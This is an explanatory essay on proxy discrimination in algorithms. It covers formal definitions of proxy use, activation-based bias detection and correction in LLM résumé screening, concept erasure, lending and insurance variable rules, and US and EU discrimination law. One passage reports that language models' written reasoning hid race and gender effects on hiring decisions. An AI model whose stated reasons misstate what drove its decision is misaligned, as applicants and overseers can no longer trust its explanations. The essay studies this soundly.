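H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(P | Z) is the uncertainty that remains about P once Z is known, and H(P, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The association is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are independent. It has to measure prediction in both directions because almost any trait can be predicted from a large enough set of inputs. A definition based only on whether the inputs predict race would rule out nearly every model.

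In a simplified version of their examples, a bank knows applicants' postcodes. There are four postcodes with equal populations. Two are entirely White and two are entirely Black, and half of each group is keen to borrow.

| Who gets a loan | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Association of postcode test with race | Influence of postcode test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the two White postcodes | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |
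| Everyone in one White and one Black postcode | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Keen applicants in White postcodes, reluctant ones in Black postcodes | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

Proxy capacity is the same in every row, since a postcode always reveals race. Comparing approval rates exposes only the first policy. The last policy is at least as objectionable, because it offers Black applicants loans only when they are unlikely to want them, but its approval rates match those of the harmless policy above it. An output test could catch it by comparing approval rates among keen applicants, which are 0 percent for Black applicants and 100 percent for others, but the tester would have to think of sorting applicants by keenness.

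*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) gives a less contrived example, in which a police force has a racially biased risk score and "repairs" it by arbitrarily lowering the scores of some members of the disadvantaged group until the group averages match. The scores that the force did not change are still biased.

Datta and colleagues pay for this precision by having to read the program. They prove that no definition based purely on how a model maps inputs to outputs can meet four reasonable requirements at once:

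- A model that uses the trait directly counts as using it.
- It still counts if a perfect stand-in, computed from other inputs, replaces the trait.
- Adding an input that the model ignores changes nothing.
- A model whose inputs are all independent of the trait never counts.

A stand-in for a trait can cancel out in the model's overall calculation, leaving no trace in its behaviour. Their method therefore needs access to the model's code, as well as data that record the trait. It also leaves people to judge whether using a stand-in is justified. One credit model in their study relied on whether the applicant had a job, which was associated with gender, and they note that a lender might defend this as a business necessity.

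### An easy case and a hard one

Weerts et al. and Datta et al. both tried their ideas on the same US census records, which researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One column gives each person's relationship to the head of the household. It lists 19,715 men and one woman as husbands, and 2,328 women and three men as wives, so its capacity to reveal sex is nearly perfect for anyone in those categories. An overall score understates this because it also covers categories such as "not in family", which contain both men and women. The column scores only 0.271 for sex on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means interchangeable.

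It is also easy here to check whether a model uses the information it holds. Datta and colleagues removed the sex column and trained a decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests to each person's data. The first test was on relationship, and its outcome was associated with sex and influenced the result. Their software then repaired the tree by replacing a later test on education with a fixed outcome. The relationship test stayed, but had much less influence. An inspector without the code could change "husband" to "wife" in a record and run the model again.

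Proxies that combine several inputs take more work to find. Weerts and colleagues describe a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Neither attending the school nor being over a certain age reveals a person's sex, but together they do. Yeom and colleagues show that in a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, a proxy can even consist of part of one term plus all of another. One term might have a strong influence on the output but only a weak association with the trait, and another a strong association but too little influence, while 70 percent of the first plus all of the second meets the thresholds for both influence and association. There are infinitely many such mixtures, so Yeom and colleagues use an optimisation method to search for the worst one.

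Changing only the proxy is much harder with photographs. It would require pictures that differ in skin colour but are otherwise identical, and Weerts and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify those precisely. With X-rays, the inspector would not even know what to change. A heat map of the pixels in a photograph that most affect the output may highlight a face without showing whether the model responds to skin colour or to something else about the face. Searching the program for a proxy is no easier, because Datta and colleagues' software can miss one spread over many weak calculations, and they left deep networks to future work.

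### Inspecting the activations

Besides a network's inputs and outputs, one can also check the activations in between. The activations at each layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If the network represents a trait in a simple way, the points for people with the trait will tend to lie further along some direction in that space than the points for people without it.

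Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this idea to test and correct language models that screen job applicants. Finding the direction takes two sets of inputs, such as descriptions of people with typically White names and people with typically Black names. Let m₁ and m₂ be the average activations for the two sets at one layer. The direction u and the midpoint b are

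u = (m₁ − m₂) / |m₁ − m₂|

b = ½ (m₁·u + m₂·u)

where the dot product m₁·u measures how far m₁ lies along u. Whenever the model processes a new applicant, the researchers replace the activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

which moves it along u to the midpoint and changes nothing else. With only two numbers per activation and group averages of (3, 5) and (1, 5), u is (1, 0) and b is 2. An applicant at (2.8, 7) moves to (2, 7), and so does one at (0.9, 7). If the two applicants differed only along u, the rest of the network now receives identical numbers for both.

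Karvonen and Marks refined the method in two ways: they scaled the difference between the averages by how much each number normally varies, and they applied the shift at every layer and for every word or word fragment. They chose the midpoint because the simpler method of setting the position along u to zero left some models unable to give a valid answer. Zero may be far from any value those models normally produce.

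Unlike the test with a new last layer, this procedure can provide evidence that the model uses information, because the researchers change the working model and observe its decisions. If neutralising the direction closes a gap between groups, the model was relying on something encoded along it.

### Hiring with realistic prompts

The study tested three commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). Each model read real résumés from people in information technology and decided whether to interview the applicant. The researchers changed only the names and pronouns, so the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or a White applicant, or from a man or a woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

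The instructions seemed to work with short prompts like those in earlier studies, and racial gaps in the open models stayed below about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With these details, gaps in interview rates reached up to 12 points, and Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The researchers suspected that language about diversity on Meta's careers page was responsible, but deleting it made little difference.

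They also tested a résumé without a name. They added one line that placed the applicant in an alumni network, either of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, which are mainly White. The models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges. This gap alone would not prove that the models had inferred race, because a college may also signal prestige or other qualities. But the gap shrank sharply when the researchers neutralised the race direction, which they had found using names in a separate set of artificial scenarios. That is fairly good evidence that the models were using something like race.

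Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed these gaps. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of models with significant gaps, using keywords and another model, and found no case where race or gender was given as a reason. For Claude 4 Sonnet, they examined 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the applicant's identity. In one pair, the model accepted a Black woman, reasoning that her government experience would transfer to the private sector, but rejected a White man and counted the same experience against him.

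For the four open models, shifting the activations reduced the gaps to typically under 1 point and always below 2.5. General ability, measured on a broad test of knowledge, fell by between 0.1 points (Mistral) and 3.7 points (the smaller Gemma-3). As a side effect, the shift raised the share of candidates the smaller Gemma-3 accepted in the realistic setting from 53.5 to 67 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain this 13.5-point rise, because closing 12-point gaps in both race and gender entirely by raising the disfavoured groups would lift the average by only 12 points.

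Later studies suggest smaller gaps, at least under simpler conditions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or White people. The one model from 2023 favoured White names by 2.1 points. The newer ones either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names by at most 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or gender. But the prompts gave little more than the firm, job title, location and date, much like the short prompts with which Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias.

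*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied an automated search to Karvonen and Marks's résumé data to find factors that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its reasoning. Across seven models, the hidden effects of race and gender on hiring were about 3 to 5 points. In many other combinations of model and factor, the model mentioned the factor too often for the search to count it as a hidden bias. Written reasoning therefore sometimes reveals what a model is responding to, but the absence of race or gender from that reasoning is only weak evidence that they did not affect the decision.

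### What neutralising a direction leaves behind

Moving activations to a midpoint removes a difference in averages along one direction, but a network can represent a trait in other ways. Suppose that, along another direction, men's activations all lie near 0 while women's are split evenly between −1 and +1. Both groups average 0, so the difference between their averages is zero, but a later layer that squares the activations can separate the groups perfectly.

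Concept erasure is the removal of a trait from a model's activations. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) explains that LEACE, the method with the best-known guarantee, ensures that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess at the trait. LEACE does not make the activations independent of the trait, so a non-linear predictor may still succeed. If the trait is correlated with the task, keeping the information the task needs may also keep some information about the trait. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that non-linear predictors readily recover traits after linear erasure. It also reports that most existing non-linear methods erase more but leave unclear whether the trait is gone or only harder to find. The paper proposes a method with a guarantee that holds only under stated conditions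 on the population.

The small gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured after their intervention are consistent with this, because a model may not use information that remains in its activations. But their evidence that the intervention worked is a comparison of interview rates, which tests the model's outputs on particular résumés and prompts.

The method also needs access that many inspectors lack. Karvonen and Marks could measure gaps in the commercial models, but could correct only the open ones, whose internal numbers anyone can read and change. Finding a direction also requires examples labelled with the trait, so nobody can neutralise a trait they did not think to label. Karvonen and Marks covered Black and White applicants, and men and women. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations.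 They found that models with further training on human preferences and norms selected women 13 percent more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8 percent more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6 percent less often than others. An employer that neutralised only race and gender would have no reason to expect the penalty for disability to disappear.

Inspecting activations can also give cause for concern about a model whose decisions look fair. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave the smaller Gemma-3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in names associated with Black or White people. It approved 27.1 percent of the applications with Black names and 27.3 percent of those with White names. But the difference between the groups' average activations grew from layer to layer until the last, where it almost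 vanished. When the researchers multiplied this difference by 40 and added it to the middle layers, the model rejected nearly all of the applicants with White names in their sample whom it had previously approved. Shifting the activations for applicants with Black names in the opposite direction had little effect. Differences between sets of names from the same racial group were much less effective at changing decisions, so the result does not come from names in general.

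Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that fair outputs are not enough. A lender could reasonably reply that its model never multiplies anything by 40, and that race had no measurable effect on its actual decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports a similar result in hiring, where changing an internal measure of expertise altered the models' decisions, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups. Both studies show that the information could affect a decision, which is stronger evidence than showing that a model holds it, but they do not show that the model uses it in its ordinary decisions.

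The lender's reply depends on the test conditions, however. The model that treated mortgage applicants equally is one of the four open models in Karvonen and Marks's study, where it also looked fair until the prompt described a real company.

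## Lists of forbidden variables in lending and insurance

Regulators rarely get to inspect the activations of a lender's model, and many credit models are built from decision trees, which have none. But any lender can hand over the list of variables its model receives. A rule can ban the protected trait from that list, ban its proxies as well, or allow only approved variables. Gillis argues that all three approaches rest on the same mistake, the "input fallacy", and tests them on the simulated mortgage lender described earlier.

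### A lender built from old mortgage files

The simulation uses about 3,000 Boston mortgage applications from 1990. The records already included each applicant's race, sex, age and marital status, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston surveyed lenders to add details of the applicant's debts, credit history, job and property. The records are old, but few public datasets describe borrowers in as much detail.

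The data do not show who repaid, so Gillis simulated the defaults. Gillis first used a statistical model to estimate each applicant's chance of rejection from about fifty characteristics, excluding race and ethnicity. Gillis then rescaled these chances so that the default rate among approved applicants matched a published figure, and used a random draw to determine whether each borrower defaulted. The simulated lender trained on 2,000 borrowers and then predicted the risk of another 2,000. For most of the tests, it used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

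Gillis warns against reading the results as facts about real borrowers. Race played no part in generating the defaults, so it should add little to a prediction that already uses most of the characteristics that did. This lender therefore has little reason to reconstruct race, although a real lender might.

### Banning the trait

A ban on using a trait such as race is meant to ensure that two applicants who differ only in that trait get the same price. Software can follow such a rule more reliably than people can. A loan officer who meets an applicant sees roughly how old she is and can't prove that it made no difference. A model without an age column gives the same result for an applicant of any age, provided its other inputs are the same, and an inspector can check that age was left out using only a record of the inputs.

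Deleting a forbidden variable may leave the same information in the other columns. Gillis removed age from the Boston data and predicted it from the remaining variables with an AUC of 0.84. For marital status, the AUC was 0.90. Both predictions were binary (above or below the median age for the Boston area, and married or not), which is easier than predicting an exact age. Gillis describes leaving out only the trait being predicted, which suggests that marital status could help to predict age. A lender who deleted both would have somewhat less information. However, the Boston data contain mostly traditional credit variables, and Gillis expects purchase histories and similar data to reveal more.

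How much this matters depends on why the trait predicts default. Race may predict default only because it is correlated with something the lender measures badly, such as wealth. If the lender gets better data on wealth, race becomes less useful and the model is less likely to reconstruct it. But if age affects repayment directly, for example because an older borrower has fewer years of earnings ahead, better data make age easier to infer without making it less useful. Gillis concludes that for such traits, a model without the trait as an input could eventually behave just like a model with it.

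Removing a trait can also widen the gap between groups. Gillis imagines a lender that cannot observe borrowers' ability, which lowers their risk of default, and sees only whether they went to college. Ability is equally common in all racial groups, but colleges discriminate against minority applicants. In Gillis's simulation, a model given only college attendance predicts a higher risk of default for minority borrowers, and adding race as an input narrows the gap.

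A hypothetical example shows why. Among both white people and minorities, half have high ability and a 4 percent default rate, and half have low ability and a 12 percent default rate. Among white people, 80 percent of those with high ability and 20 percent of those with low ability go to college. Discrimination halves both college rates for minorities. White borrowers make up 80 percent of the training data.

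| | White borrowers | Minority borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Went to college | 50% | 25% |
| Default rate, college | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Default rate, no college | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Default rate, whole group | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Average prediction with race | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Average prediction without race | 7.8% | 8.9% |

Not having a degree is weaker evidence of low ability for a minority borrower, because colleges turned away many able minority applicants. A model without race as an input cannot account for this. It predicts a default rate of about 10 percent for everyone without a degree, which mostly reflects white borrowers, and three quarters of minority borrowers have no degree. The ban on race has therefore created a gap of 1.1 percentage points between the predictions for groups that are equally likely to repay.

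Gillis doubts that adding race would help where the trait itself is related to default. US law may also bar lenders from using race, even to correct such an error. But nobody can tell from the variable list whether deleting the trait will narrow the gap or widen it.

### Banning the proxies

If other variables can replace the trait, the obvious response is to ban those too. Gillis cites a model bill by Hurley and Adebayo that would stop credit scores from giving significant weight to data points, "or combinations of data points", that are highly correlated with race, sex, age and similar traits. In 2019 the US housing department proposed a related provision, which would have let a lender accused of discrimination defend its algorithm by showing that none of the factors relied materially on close substitutes for a protected trait. The department dropped the provision from its final rule in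 2020.

Anyone who writes such a list needs a definition of a proxy. If a high correlation with a protected trait is enough, the ban may remove much of an ordinary credit file, because most variables that lenders have always used are correlated with some protected trait. A narrower definition covers only variables that predict default solely through the trait. That would allow lenders to use income, but applying it requires knowing what causes default, and Gillis argues that nobody understands this well enough. Even the postcode, the standard example of a proxy for race, may help predict risk in its own right, because house prices change differently in different areas. A borrower's type of phone is harder to classify. Buying a new phone hardly changes anyone's chance of repaying a loan, but the phone may predict default because it is correlated with income or something else.

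Gillis tested the simpler definition by removing race and the ten variables most correlated with it. The median predicted risk was still higher for minority borrowers than for white borrowers. The gap shrank, but partly because a model with fewer variables gives people more similar predictions.

Gillis attributes the remaining gap to combinations of variables, which can reveal more about race than each variable's own correlation with it suggests. This can happen, but the experiment is weak evidence that it happened here. The groups differ in characteristics that generated the simulated defaults, so a model that used those characteristics only as direct predictors of default would also produce a gap. Showing that the remaining variables were acting as a substitute for race would require measuring how well they jointly predict race after the deletion, then testing whether the model's predictions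 depended on that. The experiment does show that deleting the ten most likely proxies for race does not equalise predicted risk. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the rule was meant to equalise risk or only to stop lenders from using race.

Gillis also reports that lenders' ordinary variables identify Black borrowers more accurately than postcode areas do, but the two accuracy scores printed beside this claim indicate the opposite, in both the published article and an earlier version. If the claim is correct, the best-known proxy reveals less than variables that nobody thinks of banning. Given the conflict, it is safer not to rely on the comparison.

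### Training with the trait and masking it afterwards

Another approach keeps the proxies but tries to stop them from standing in for the trait. The lender includes the trait in training, so that the model can attribute the trait's effect to the trait rather than to the proxies. When scoring real applicants, the lender enters the same value for everyone.

In an invented example, the risk of default is 4 percent, plus 2 points for people who pay mostly in cash and 6 points for older people. The two age groups are the same size, and 80 percent of older people but only 20 percent of younger people pay mostly in cash. If the lender leaves out age, the model predicts 10.8 percent for people who pay mostly in cash and 5.2 percent for the rest. Paying in cash then appears to add 5.6 points, because most people who do it are older. If the lender includes age in training, an ordinary regression with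 enough data will find the correct 2 points for cash and 6 for age. The lender can then enter the average age for every applicant, which adds 3 points to each prediction.

| Model | Average prediction, older | Average prediction, younger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age used throughout | 11.6% | 4.4% | 7.2 points |
| Age left out | 9.7% | 6.3% | 3.4 points |
| Age used in training, then masked | 8.6% | 7.4% | 1.2 points |

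Leaving age out removes about half of the gap in this case. Masking removes more, and the remaining 1.2 points come from the real difference in risk between people who pay in cash and people who don't.

Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, tested this approach on US mortgage data and German credit data using a lasso, a regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero. The penalty helps when there are many variables, but it also makes the lasso unreliable for separating a trait from its proxies. If age and a few other variables carry similar information, the lasso can predict about equally well by giving weight to either age or the others, and small differences between samples can determine which get the weight. Gillis found that the weight on the protected trait varied from one model to the next. After masking, the models produced meaningfully different predictions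 and different gaps between groups. If the lasso gave age no weight in the example above, there would be nothing to mask, and the gap would return to 3.4 points.

This criticism of masking applies to models that choose among many overlapping variables, which is the kind of problem lenders adopt machine learning for. It is weaker for a regression with a few inputs and plenty of data. Masking also doesn't help the minority borrowers in the college example. Predictions for them improve only if the model uses race when it makes a decision, and with race masked the gap stays at about 1.1 points.

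### Allowing only approved variables

Both kinds of ban let the lender use any variable that nobody thought to forbid. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) propose that insurance rules instead "only allow actors to use pre-approved variables" (quoted in Gillis). They also suggest that companies might have to convince a regulator that each variable has a causal connection to the outcome. An approved list excludes all the purchase histories and phone types until someone makes a case for them. It also leaves fewer variables available, which limits how many weak predictors a model can combine.

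Somebody still has to decide what to approve. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, offer a statistical test for this, which they derive from US employment discrimination cases. It starts from a legitimate target, such as creditworthiness, and splits each variable into a part that the target explains and a part that it doesn't. As a regression, the split can be written

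x = a + b·y + e

where x is the variable, y is the target, a and b are fitted numbers, and e is the residual, the part of x that has nothing to do with the target. If the residual is correlated with a protected trait, the lender may not use the variable.

College attendance fails this test in the example above. At the same level of ability, minority borrowers are half as likely to have gone to college, so their residual is lower on average. A lender that follows the test and has no other information must predict an 8 percent risk for everybody. That prediction is correct on average for both groups, so here the input rule removes the unfair gap without using anyone's race in a lending decision. But the lender can no longer tell high-ability borrowers from low-ability ones, so it overestimates the risk of high-ability borrowers, which is actually 4 percent.

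The accountability test is also harder to evade than a ban on highly correlated variables, which can miss all 25 of the weak clues to age described earlier. The test excludes a variable if there is any clear correlation between the residual and the trait, so it would exclude those 25 unless creditworthiness explained their link with age. Two variables that reveal age only in combination would still pass, because the test examines each variable separately.

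Bartlett and colleagues prefer this to checking results. They argue that policies focused on outputs may "facilitate illegitimate discrimination", or may require corrections that US courts are unlikely to accept. For example, if a lender adjusts its prices until the groups match, but the groups differ in risk, some people will pay more than others who are equally likely to repay, because of their group. The accountability test aims instead to protect members of a disadvantaged group who are as well qualified as anyone else.

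### What an approved list costs

Gillis objects first that the test is too strict to be practical. Even traditional credit variables would probably fail it, and lenders might then have to charge everyone the same. An earlier, more lenient proposal by Bartlett and co-authors would permit variables that belong to an economic model of repayment, which includes debt, credit score, income, wealth and regular expenses. But lenders seldom observe wealth, for instance, and have to estimate it from other variables, so someone must judge by intuition which of those are close enough to wealth to count. The economic model may also be incomplete. Research on small loans in developing countries suggests that people default less when repayment is public, because their reputation is at stake, and the model includes no such factor. If a missing factor like this matters more in minority communities, leaving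 it out could make predictions for those communities worse.

A regulator could avoid these judgements by approving only the variables lenders already use. Gillis thinks this would entrench disadvantage. In 2010, about 26 million US adults, or 11 percent, had no credit record, and another 19 million had records too thin or too old to score. Black and Hispanic people were more likely than others to lack a score. Many people without scores pay rent and phone bills on time, but traditional scores ignore these payments, and a list confined to traditional variables would prevent lenders from considering them.

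There is some evidence that using a wider range of data helps borrowers. The US consumer finance regulator reported that one algorithmic lender's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, with interest rates 16 percent lower on average for approved loans. But these overall figures do not show which borrowers benefit. In another study that Gillis cites, Fuster and colleagues predicted that machine learning would bring more people into the mortgage market and slightly reduce racial differences in approval, but widen the differences in interest rates, with Black and Hispanic borrowers paying more. So a restrictive list may keep some people from borrowing and protect others from higher prices.

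Gillis also argues that short lists of permitted variables make predictions less accurate. When the simulated lender had only a few traditional variables, such as income, the ratio of debt to income and the terms of the loan, its AUC for default fell and its predictions bunched around the average. Some loss was to be expected, because the defaults were generated from about fifty characteristics and a model given only a few of them is bound to miss something. The simulation can't show how much accuracy a real lender would lose. Lost accuracy matters to borrowers as well as lenders, because a lender that cannot tell good risks from bad ones may refuse a whole category of applicants.

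### A threshold for each variable

Lenders still need some kind of list in the meantime. According to interviews by Black and colleagues, many sort variables into green, yellow and red using judgement and improvised statistics, and complain that regulators have given them no concrete measure. In November 2026, a researcher at Upstart, a US company that runs an AI lending marketplace, proposed one in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026). It flags a variable if any value or range of values predicts membership in a protected group too reliably.

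The threshold for "too reliably" is

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence the lender is willing to tolerate. More exactly, B is how many times more common a value must be inside the group than outside it before the lender flags the variable. Suppose the group makes up 20 percent of applicants and the lender sets B at 19. Then

T = (19 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 19 × 0.2) = 3.8 / 4.6 = 0.826

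and the test flags a variable if at least 82.6 percent of the people with some value of it belong to the group.

Unlike a fixed cut-off, the formula adjusts for the size of the group. Suppose a lender flagged a value only when at least 95 percent of the people who have it belong to the group. For a group that makes up half of applicants, the value would have to be 19 times more common inside the group than outside it. For a group that makes up 3 percent, it would have to be about 614 times more common, so hardly any variable could count as a proxy for a small minority.

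Looking for the most revealing value also catches proxies that an average would miss. Sharma created an artificial variable that revealed little about group membership except in one narrow range, where 91 percent of people belonged to the group. Its AUC for group membership was 0.52, barely better than guessing. On the census records that Weerts and colleagues used, an average measure rated being from the United States as more informative about whether someone was Asian or Pacific Islander than being from China, India or Vietnam, because so few people in the data came from those three countries. The new test flagged the three Asian countries.

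US lenders usually don't know their applicants' race and estimate it from surnames and addresses, which can make a variable seem less closely tied to race than it is. In one of Sharma's illustrations, a range in which 95 percent of people belong to the group appears to contain only 86 percent. The lender can lower the threshold to compensate, provided that the errors in the estimate are unrelated to the variable being tested. This correction fails for postcodes, the most familiar proxy, because the estimate itself uses the address and its errors are therefore related to the postcode.

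A bigger limitation is that the test examines one variable at a time. Sharma acknowledges that several variables can each pass and still reveal the trait together. The 25 weak clues are an example. Each answer is only 1.5 times more common in one age group than in the other, so with two equal groups, 60 percent of the people who give it belong to the group where it is more common. The threshold is 95 percent with B at 19, and would still be 75 percent if the lender lowered B to 3. All 25 clues pass, although a majority vote among them can usually identify the age group.

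Sharma's remedy for flagged variables relies on the joint information that the test misses. The lender keeps a flagged variable but adds a correction to it, which a second model calculates from the applicant's other variables. In data on Californian incomes, where very little schooling indicated membership of one racial category, deleting education lowered the AUC for predicting income from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the correction kept between 51 and 89 percent of the accuracy that education had added, depending on how strongly it altered the variable. But the second model can only correct the right applicants' values if the other variables jointly carry information about group membership. Sharma deliberately included two variables in the artificial data that did so, although each passed the test individually. Those variables then go into the lending model along with the corrected one,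 so the correction stops one variable from revealing the trait by itself but leaves the joint information available to the model.

Sharma relies on tests for disparate impact to deal with that joint information, but the US consumer finance regulator has stopped using that standard under the main credit statute. Upstart funded the research, has patents pending on some of the methods and would benefit if regulators accepted them. This conflict of interest is a reason for others to repeat the experiments, but it hardly affects the threshold formula, which is Bayes' rule, or the admission about combined variables, which is against the company's interest.

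### Insurance prices without sex

Insurers have a more obvious reason than most lenders to use a protected trait. Women live longer than men on average, so a lifetime income costs more to provide to a woman. Gillis notes that many US states nevertheless forbid insurers from using sex to price life and health insurance. The European Union went further in 2011, when its Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums where statistics supported the difference. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organisation, had brought the case.

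If the ban works as intended, it moves money between the sexes. Gillis points out that charging people with different risks the same price can amount to a subsidy from one group to the other, which blurs the line between preventing discrimination and redistributing. Suppose a car insurer prices at cost and covers equal numbers of young men, who cost it an average of €900 a year, and young women, who cost it €600. If it knows only their age, it must charge them all €750, so the men pay €150 less than they would if the insurer could price by sex, and the women pay €150 more.

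Real insurers also ask about details such as the car, the driver's occupation and the annual mileage. Suppose the answers sort drivers into a mostly male category and a mostly female one, and the insurer charges each category its average cost. To isolate the effect of the ban, suppose too that the answers help predict accidents only because they correlate with sex. The gap between the average premiums of men and women then depends on how often the category matches the driver's sex.

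| Drivers whose category matches their sex | Average premium, men | Average premium, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | €750 | €750 | €0 |
| 60% | €756 | €744 | €12 |
| 85% | €824 | €677 | €147 |
| 98% | €888 | €612 | €276 |

A single weak clue brings back only €12 of the original €300 difference, so the ban works when an insurer asks few questions. About half of the difference returns with 25 independent weak clues (the 85 percent in the third row), and nearly all of it returns with 101. The ban also changes which women pay more. At 98 percent, most women pay €606, almost what they paid before the ban. The 2 percent whose cars and jobs put them in the mostly male category pay €894, though they are no more likely to have an accident than other women.

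## What discrimination law examines: inputs, intent or effects

Whether such an insurer, or a lender in the same position, has broken the law depends on whether a court examines the list of inputs, the reasons for choosing them, or the resulting prices. US law has traditionally allowed two kinds of claim that differ in which of these the court examines, and in 2026 the main federal credit regulator rejected one of them.

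### One lender, two kinds of claim

Suppose a car-loan company trains a model on job records, purchase histories and past loans, but does not give it applicants' sex. One year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. The model approves 700 of the men and 560 of the women, and a woman it turned down sues.

She could claim disparate treatment, meaning that the lender treated her differently because she is a woman. If the model had a column for sex, her claim would be straightforward, and it wouldn't matter whether the lender disliked women or only wanted better predictions. Without that column, she has to show that the lender chose a neutral-looking input to disguise sex discrimination. An e-mail from a manager asking for a variable that keeps women out would be strong evidence. The 14-point gap in approval rates might support her case, but it could have an innocent explanation.

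Her other option is a disparate impact claim, which challenges a neutral practice that burdens a protected group disproportionately without sufficient justification. The court first asks whether the model approves women much less often than men. If it does, the court asks whether the model meets a legitimate business need, and then whether the lender could meet that need about as well with less harm to women. Suppose an expert retrains the model without some of the purchase data, and the new version approves 680 men and 640 women with the same expected losses. She then has a good case, and she doesn't need to show that the original model inferred her sex.

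The first premise behind an input rule is that the harm occurs only if the system uses the trait. This is true by definition in a disparate treatment claim but not in a disparate impact claim, because a model can burden women without containing any information about which people are women.

A disparate impact claim against a trained model is hard to win. Predicting default is a legitimate need, and the lender trained the model to do exactly that, so the claim depends largely on whether a better alternative exists. The applicant can't easily find one without the lender's data. She also needs approval rates by sex, and US rules generally stop car lenders from asking applicants their sex.

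### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The EU's equality directives prohibit both kinds of discrimination in credit on grounds of sex and of racial or ethnic origin.

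| Claim | Role of inputs | Role of results | Is intent needed? | Can the lender justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Central | Evidence of intent | Yes, if the criterion is neutral | Rarely |
| US disparate impact | Help to identify an alternative | Starting point | No | Yes |
| EU direct discrimination | Central | Supporting evidence | No | Rarely |
| EU indirect discrimination | Identify the criterion | Starting point | No | Yes |

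In the Dekker case of 1990, a Dutch employer turned down a pregnant applicant because its insurer would not cover the cost of her leave. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant, and that the employer's motive was irrelevant. Using a stand-in tied closely enough to a protected trait can therefore count as using the trait itself.

The court has been much less willing to accept looser proxies. In 2017 it considered a Danish finance company that demanded extra proof of identity from people born outside the EU and a few associated countries, including a car buyer born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. It found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, because country of birth does not by itself establish someone's ethnic origin. A statistician would call country of birth a proxy for ethnicity, so the legal idea of a proxy can be narrower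 than the statistical one. A model that infers sex correctly 98 percent of the time falls between these cases. If a court treated its inference as a neutral criterion, the applicant could still claim indirect discrimination, and the lender would have to justify the result.

### The US credit rule of 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally covered sex and marital status, and Congress added race, age and other traits in 1976. In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the act's regulations at the time, included a sentence saying that Congress had intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, and that sentence remained for almost fifty years.

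The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has since taken over the regulations. On 22 April 2026 it published *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that replaces the sentence with one stating that the act provides no effects test. About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the draft, most of them to oppose it, but the CFPB adopted it unchanged. The rule took effect on 21 July.

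The CFPB's new official commentary keeps one route for challenging neutral criteria, which remain unlawful if they stand in for a protected trait and someone deliberately chose or used them to help or harm people with that trait.

The CFPB bases the change on the wording of the act. When the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other statutes, it has looked for language about consequences. The employment statute forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of race, and the Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit act says only that a creditor may not "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a listed trait. The CFPB reads that phrase as covering treatment, not effects.

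A 2015 Supreme Court decision poses a problem for this reading. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act's separate section on property loans and similar transactions allows disparate-impact claims, even though that section also says "discriminate against" and also lacks any language about effects. The CFPB replies that the section is accompanied by an exemption for property appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected traits. That exemption would be pointless unless effects counted, because considering such factors could not otherwise be illegal. The exemptions in the credit act are different. One, for example, lets scoring systems use age, which would otherwise be disparate treatment.

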